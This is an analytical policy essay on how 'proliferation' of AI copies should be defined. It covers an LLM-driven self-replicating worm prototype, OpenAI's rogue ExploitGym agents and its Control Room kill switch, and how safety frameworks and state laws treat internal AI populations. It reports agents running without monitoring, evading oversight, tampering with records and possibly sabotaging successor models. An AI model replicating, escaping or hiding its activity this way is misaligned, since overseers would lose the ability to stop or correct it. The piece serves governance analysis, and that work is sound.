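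Nobody has reported an escaped replicator, and laboratory prototypes come closest. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a computer worm built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. The worm breaks into a computer, uses its graphics processor to run a language model, and has the model plan the next attack. In tests it found about 80% of the security flaws, exploited about 53% of those it found, and then copied itself 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for a complete attack. The worm had ready-made tools to help it at each stage.

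The worm runs on a model whose weights a developer published in 2025, so no AI had to steal its own weights, and no company can cut off the worm's access to the model. An unauthorized population of AIs can therefore arise from a model that was released openly, and monitoring for escapes from AI companies would miss it.

### How much control people have in each case

Knowing where a population runs and who permitted it does not show whether people can stop it. A company's research agents may be under tight control or hardly any. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs 22 days after its responders traced an alert to them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch the company has since built. The switch connects to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room fails, the models stop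 too, so an agent could not free itself by crashing the system.

The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If everything works, the process takes about an hour, during which 10,000 agents writing 66 tokens a second would produce 2.4 billion tokens. An hour is still a great improvement on 22 days, but the process depends on the monitoring detecting the problem at all.

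Rogue deployments vary just as much. Staff might find and stop a dozen secretly launched agents the same afternoon, but a group with administrator access could interfere with the records that would reveal its activity.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, control of the copies is divided among the users. Each person who runs a Qwen model can switch off that copy, but Alibaba cannot switch off everyone's. A developer that licenses its weights to a few cloud providers knows who they are and can require them by contract to stop running the model. Although both developers have permitted copies outside their own data centres, only the second has much chance of stopping them all.

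A self-replicating AI can be easy to stop if it runs on a test network that researchers can unplug, but it would be far harder to stop once it had spread to machines with many owners in several countries.

### Reasons to keep the word for escape

One reason to reserve "proliferation" for copies that have escaped human control is that escape is hard to reverse, because a single copy that people miss can start the spread again. While every copy is inside the company, the company can cut the power to all of them. A separate word for losing that option would help people notice when they are close to losing it.

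Escape also gives researchers something definite to test. A copied model either runs on the target machine or it doesn't, and testers can measure the skills involved one at a time. Automated research is much harder to define and measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic adjusted the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and it acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, AI would not cross the threshold if it made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed level because other sources of progress were declining.

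However, an ability that is easy to test may not be a good warning of danger. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, partly to have a threshold while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024 it changed the trigger to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, after concluding that replication at the levels it first had in mind did not call for the stricter safeguards.

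The remaining argument is that a population people can switch off is different in kind from one they can't. A company that runs a million copies to answer customers' questions has not lost control of them, and if "proliferation" covered every such expansion, people would stop treating the word as a warning. People also associate the word with arms-control remedies, such as guarding the weights and restricting chip sales. Those remedies make sense against theft and escape, but guarding the weights does nothing about copies the company chose to run.

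### Reasons to use it more widely

The main reason for defining "proliferation" more broadly is that most of what makes a large population of AI copies powerful does not depend on escape. The best chips, most of the compute for experiments and the training of the next model are inside the company. Someone who watches only for escape could miss a company doubling the speed of its research and handing most of the decisions to its agents.

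Anthropic made a similar point in May 2025, when it explained why its security standard did not cover certain insiders. It wrote that the threats from AI able to automate research involve AI systems carrying out sabotage from within and "generally do not depend on model weight theft".

A company can also have formal control over its agents but no control in practice. OpenAI had the authority to stop the July agents, but according to Constantin, it was not monitoring the model. By Jakub Pachocki's account, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

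The difference in reversibility is also not clear-cut. A company can stop its agents in seconds, but the code and training data they produced may already have shaped a new model. To undo that influence, the company would have to find out what the agents changed and perhaps retrain the model. This would cost much more if the company had already built several generations on top of it.

Either definition can obscure some risks. If proliferation means escape, people tend to ask whether the company's defences will hold and assume that everything behind them is under control. If it means any growth in numbers, 300,000 copies fixing routine bugs sound more dangerous than a dozen with access to the training code. The wider definition can also make an irreversible open release sound no more serious than an expansion that a manager could quickly reverse.

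The arms-control terms "vertical" and "horizontal" proliferation would resolve most of the ambiguity. A company that runs more copies of its own AI is proliferating vertically, and weights that spread to new holders through release, theft or escape are proliferating horizontally. "Loss of control" can then remain a separate term. If proliferation meant leaving human control, nobody could describe a population as proliferating until control had already been lost, but the useful time to ask about control is while the population is growing. Vertical growth would be a reason to check that staff can still follow and stop the work, without implying that they cannot.

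### What the companies' own rules would catch

The definition of "proliferation" has practical effects where rules require someone to act. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. The three frameworks below now focus less on replication and more on automated research.

| Framework | Replication | Automated AI research | Internal use |
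|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A trigger until October 2024, and not among the present thresholds | Models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Risk reports must cover models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An area of research with no threshold | "High" and "Critical" levels of self-improvement | Covers major new agents even if only staff use them |
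| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No separate heading | Thresholds in the same section as misalignment | Safety reviews of large-scale internal use at advanced levels |

OpenAI says it made the change because the threat models for replication were not mature enough. Before setting thresholds for a danger, it wants a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its definition of replication also leaves out cases that rely on other abilities it already tracks, so an AI that spread by hacking would come under cybersecurity.

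A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect is equal to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI's framework then requires stronger security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft and tampering. The framework also requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", but that rule depends on a model's hacking ability rather than its effect on research.

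The Critical level is fully automated research. One sign of it would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other would be a gain as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 about every four weeks for several months, which is five times as fast as such progress was in 2024. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The speed test would identify the change late, because if "several months" means three, the company would have gone through about three generations of models before meeting it.

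The threshold OpenAI crossed in 2026 was for cybersecurity, not the number of copies. In July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that some experts thought the agents had reached a category where the company's own policies required a temporary pause. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for the models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity.

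Restricting one model did little to reduce the company's total use of AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after August 7, when OpenAI moved them to more secure environments. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. That works out to a drop of about 2% in the total across the jobs in the analysis.

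The shift was not necessarily a failure, since the purpose was to contain Astra's hacking ability and the other models had less of it. But a similar shift could defeat a rule aimed at slowing automated research, because a company told to stop using its best model could give the same chips to its second-best and run more copies.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to taking the size of a population into account. It requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The policy does not specify how many copies count as large-scale.

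A separate threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive systems. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where models could manipulate how their successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. It recommends that a developer in this position make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage with lasting catastrophic effects. This threshold describes the danger of a population of copies inside the company well, and it does not require the models to be able to leave.

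The obligations that follow from crossing the threshold are weaker than the descriptions of it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic replaced an earlier commitment to pause development with a more flexible arrangement in February 2026. The company now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if only the careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay a highly capable model if the company clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. The argument may be right, but under this policy, crossing the threshold in a close race would lead to more reporting and safeguards and not necessarily to a pause.

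Google DeepMind's approach has moved in a similar direction. The first version of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) treated autonomy as a separate area of risk. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* puts machine-learning research and misalignment in one section, along with a level for stealth and awareness of being tested. The company also extended its safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, calls it an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

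Suppose a company with 2,000 research agents started another 298,000 copies of the same model. OpenAI's framework applies to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. Its examples include releasing the weights and adding major features but not running more copies, although an internal safety group could decide that this counts. Anthropic would have to include the model in its next risk report if the research were fully autonomous. Google DeepMind would have to carry out a safety review if the model had reached the company's advanced research levels. None of the three would have to stop because of the increase alone.

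### What the laws reach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use.

OpenAI's response to the law covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight. It could therefore fail to cover a very large population of AI copies that followed instructions. The risks OpenAI considers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A company that gradually handed its decisions to agents might never have such an incident.

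SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not come from a test designed to provoke it. If staff failed to notice what their agents were doing, and the agents neither deceived nor hurt anyone, the company might have nothing to report.

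New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If the auditors compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they will examine the AI copies working inside the company only as far as the framework covers them.

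The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. It calls for risk assessment during development as well as after release. But the duties behind the code apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so they might not cover a model that never left its developer's research division.

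Whether the law covers a developer usually depends on the computing power used to train its model and on the company's revenue, not on how many copies it runs. A developer that ran a hundred times as many agents would keep the same legal status unless the increase changed its own assessment of the risk.

Counting copies would be a poor test because a company could stay under a limit by running fewer copies at higher speed. The share of computing power that goes to automated researchers would be harder to manipulate. Regulators could also ask how many hours agents work for each hour of human research, a figure that OpenAI already publishes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes the company as saying that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research progress. Neither figure would show whether staff could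 stop the agents, but regulators could treat a sudden rise in either as a reason to check.

### Proposals aimed at internal use

METR wants outsiders to periodically assess the risks from every frontier developer's internal use of AI. Regular visits could reveal that a population of copies had grown since the last model release, but yearly or twice-yearly visits would miss changes as fast as those between METR's spring pilot and the July attack. METR also wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

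OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes an earlier check. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would become a safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The check would catch dangerous training that happens before release, as the improvised message channels did in May. It would not apply when a company only ran more copies of a model it had finished training.

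The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is about the speed of automated research itself. According to Clark, about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed it, including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The letter warns that AI abilities may grow faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

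The letter treats fast research inside companies as a danger even if no AI escapes, a point that the narrow meaning of "proliferation" tends to hide. But the signatories ask only for the means to slow down. The letter sets no threshold and does not commit their employers to anything.

Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

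The wait would cover a period that most existing rules don't, after a company has trained a model but before the model joins the research. Staff and outside evaluators could study the model while it had less opportunity to influence its successor. The older models would keep working, so research would continue at its previous speed.

The cost of waiting would grow as the models improved. Suppose the current model makes research on algorithms three times as fast as it was without AI, and the new one would make it five times as fast. A 90-day wait would then cost the company:

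90 × (5 − 3) = 180 days of progress at the speed before AI

If the new model would raise the speed to ten times, the company would lose 630 days of progress by waiting. It would therefore be most tempted to cheat with the models that most needed study. It could also easily start early without anyone outside knowing, which is a good reason to have evaluators in the building. The wait applies only when a model is much stronger, so a company could avoid it by making many smaller improvements or by running more copies of the model it already had.

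David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, often by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to compete. The suspicion has some basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and their companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor could.

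The objection is weaker against the waiting period. Only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait, so the rule would burden the leaders most and give their rivals time to catch up. A revenue threshold like New York's could also exempt small developers from the fixed costs. Capture seems most likely with the power to block training, because officials would depend heavily on the leading companies' expertise to decide which runs were too risky, including their competitors' runs.
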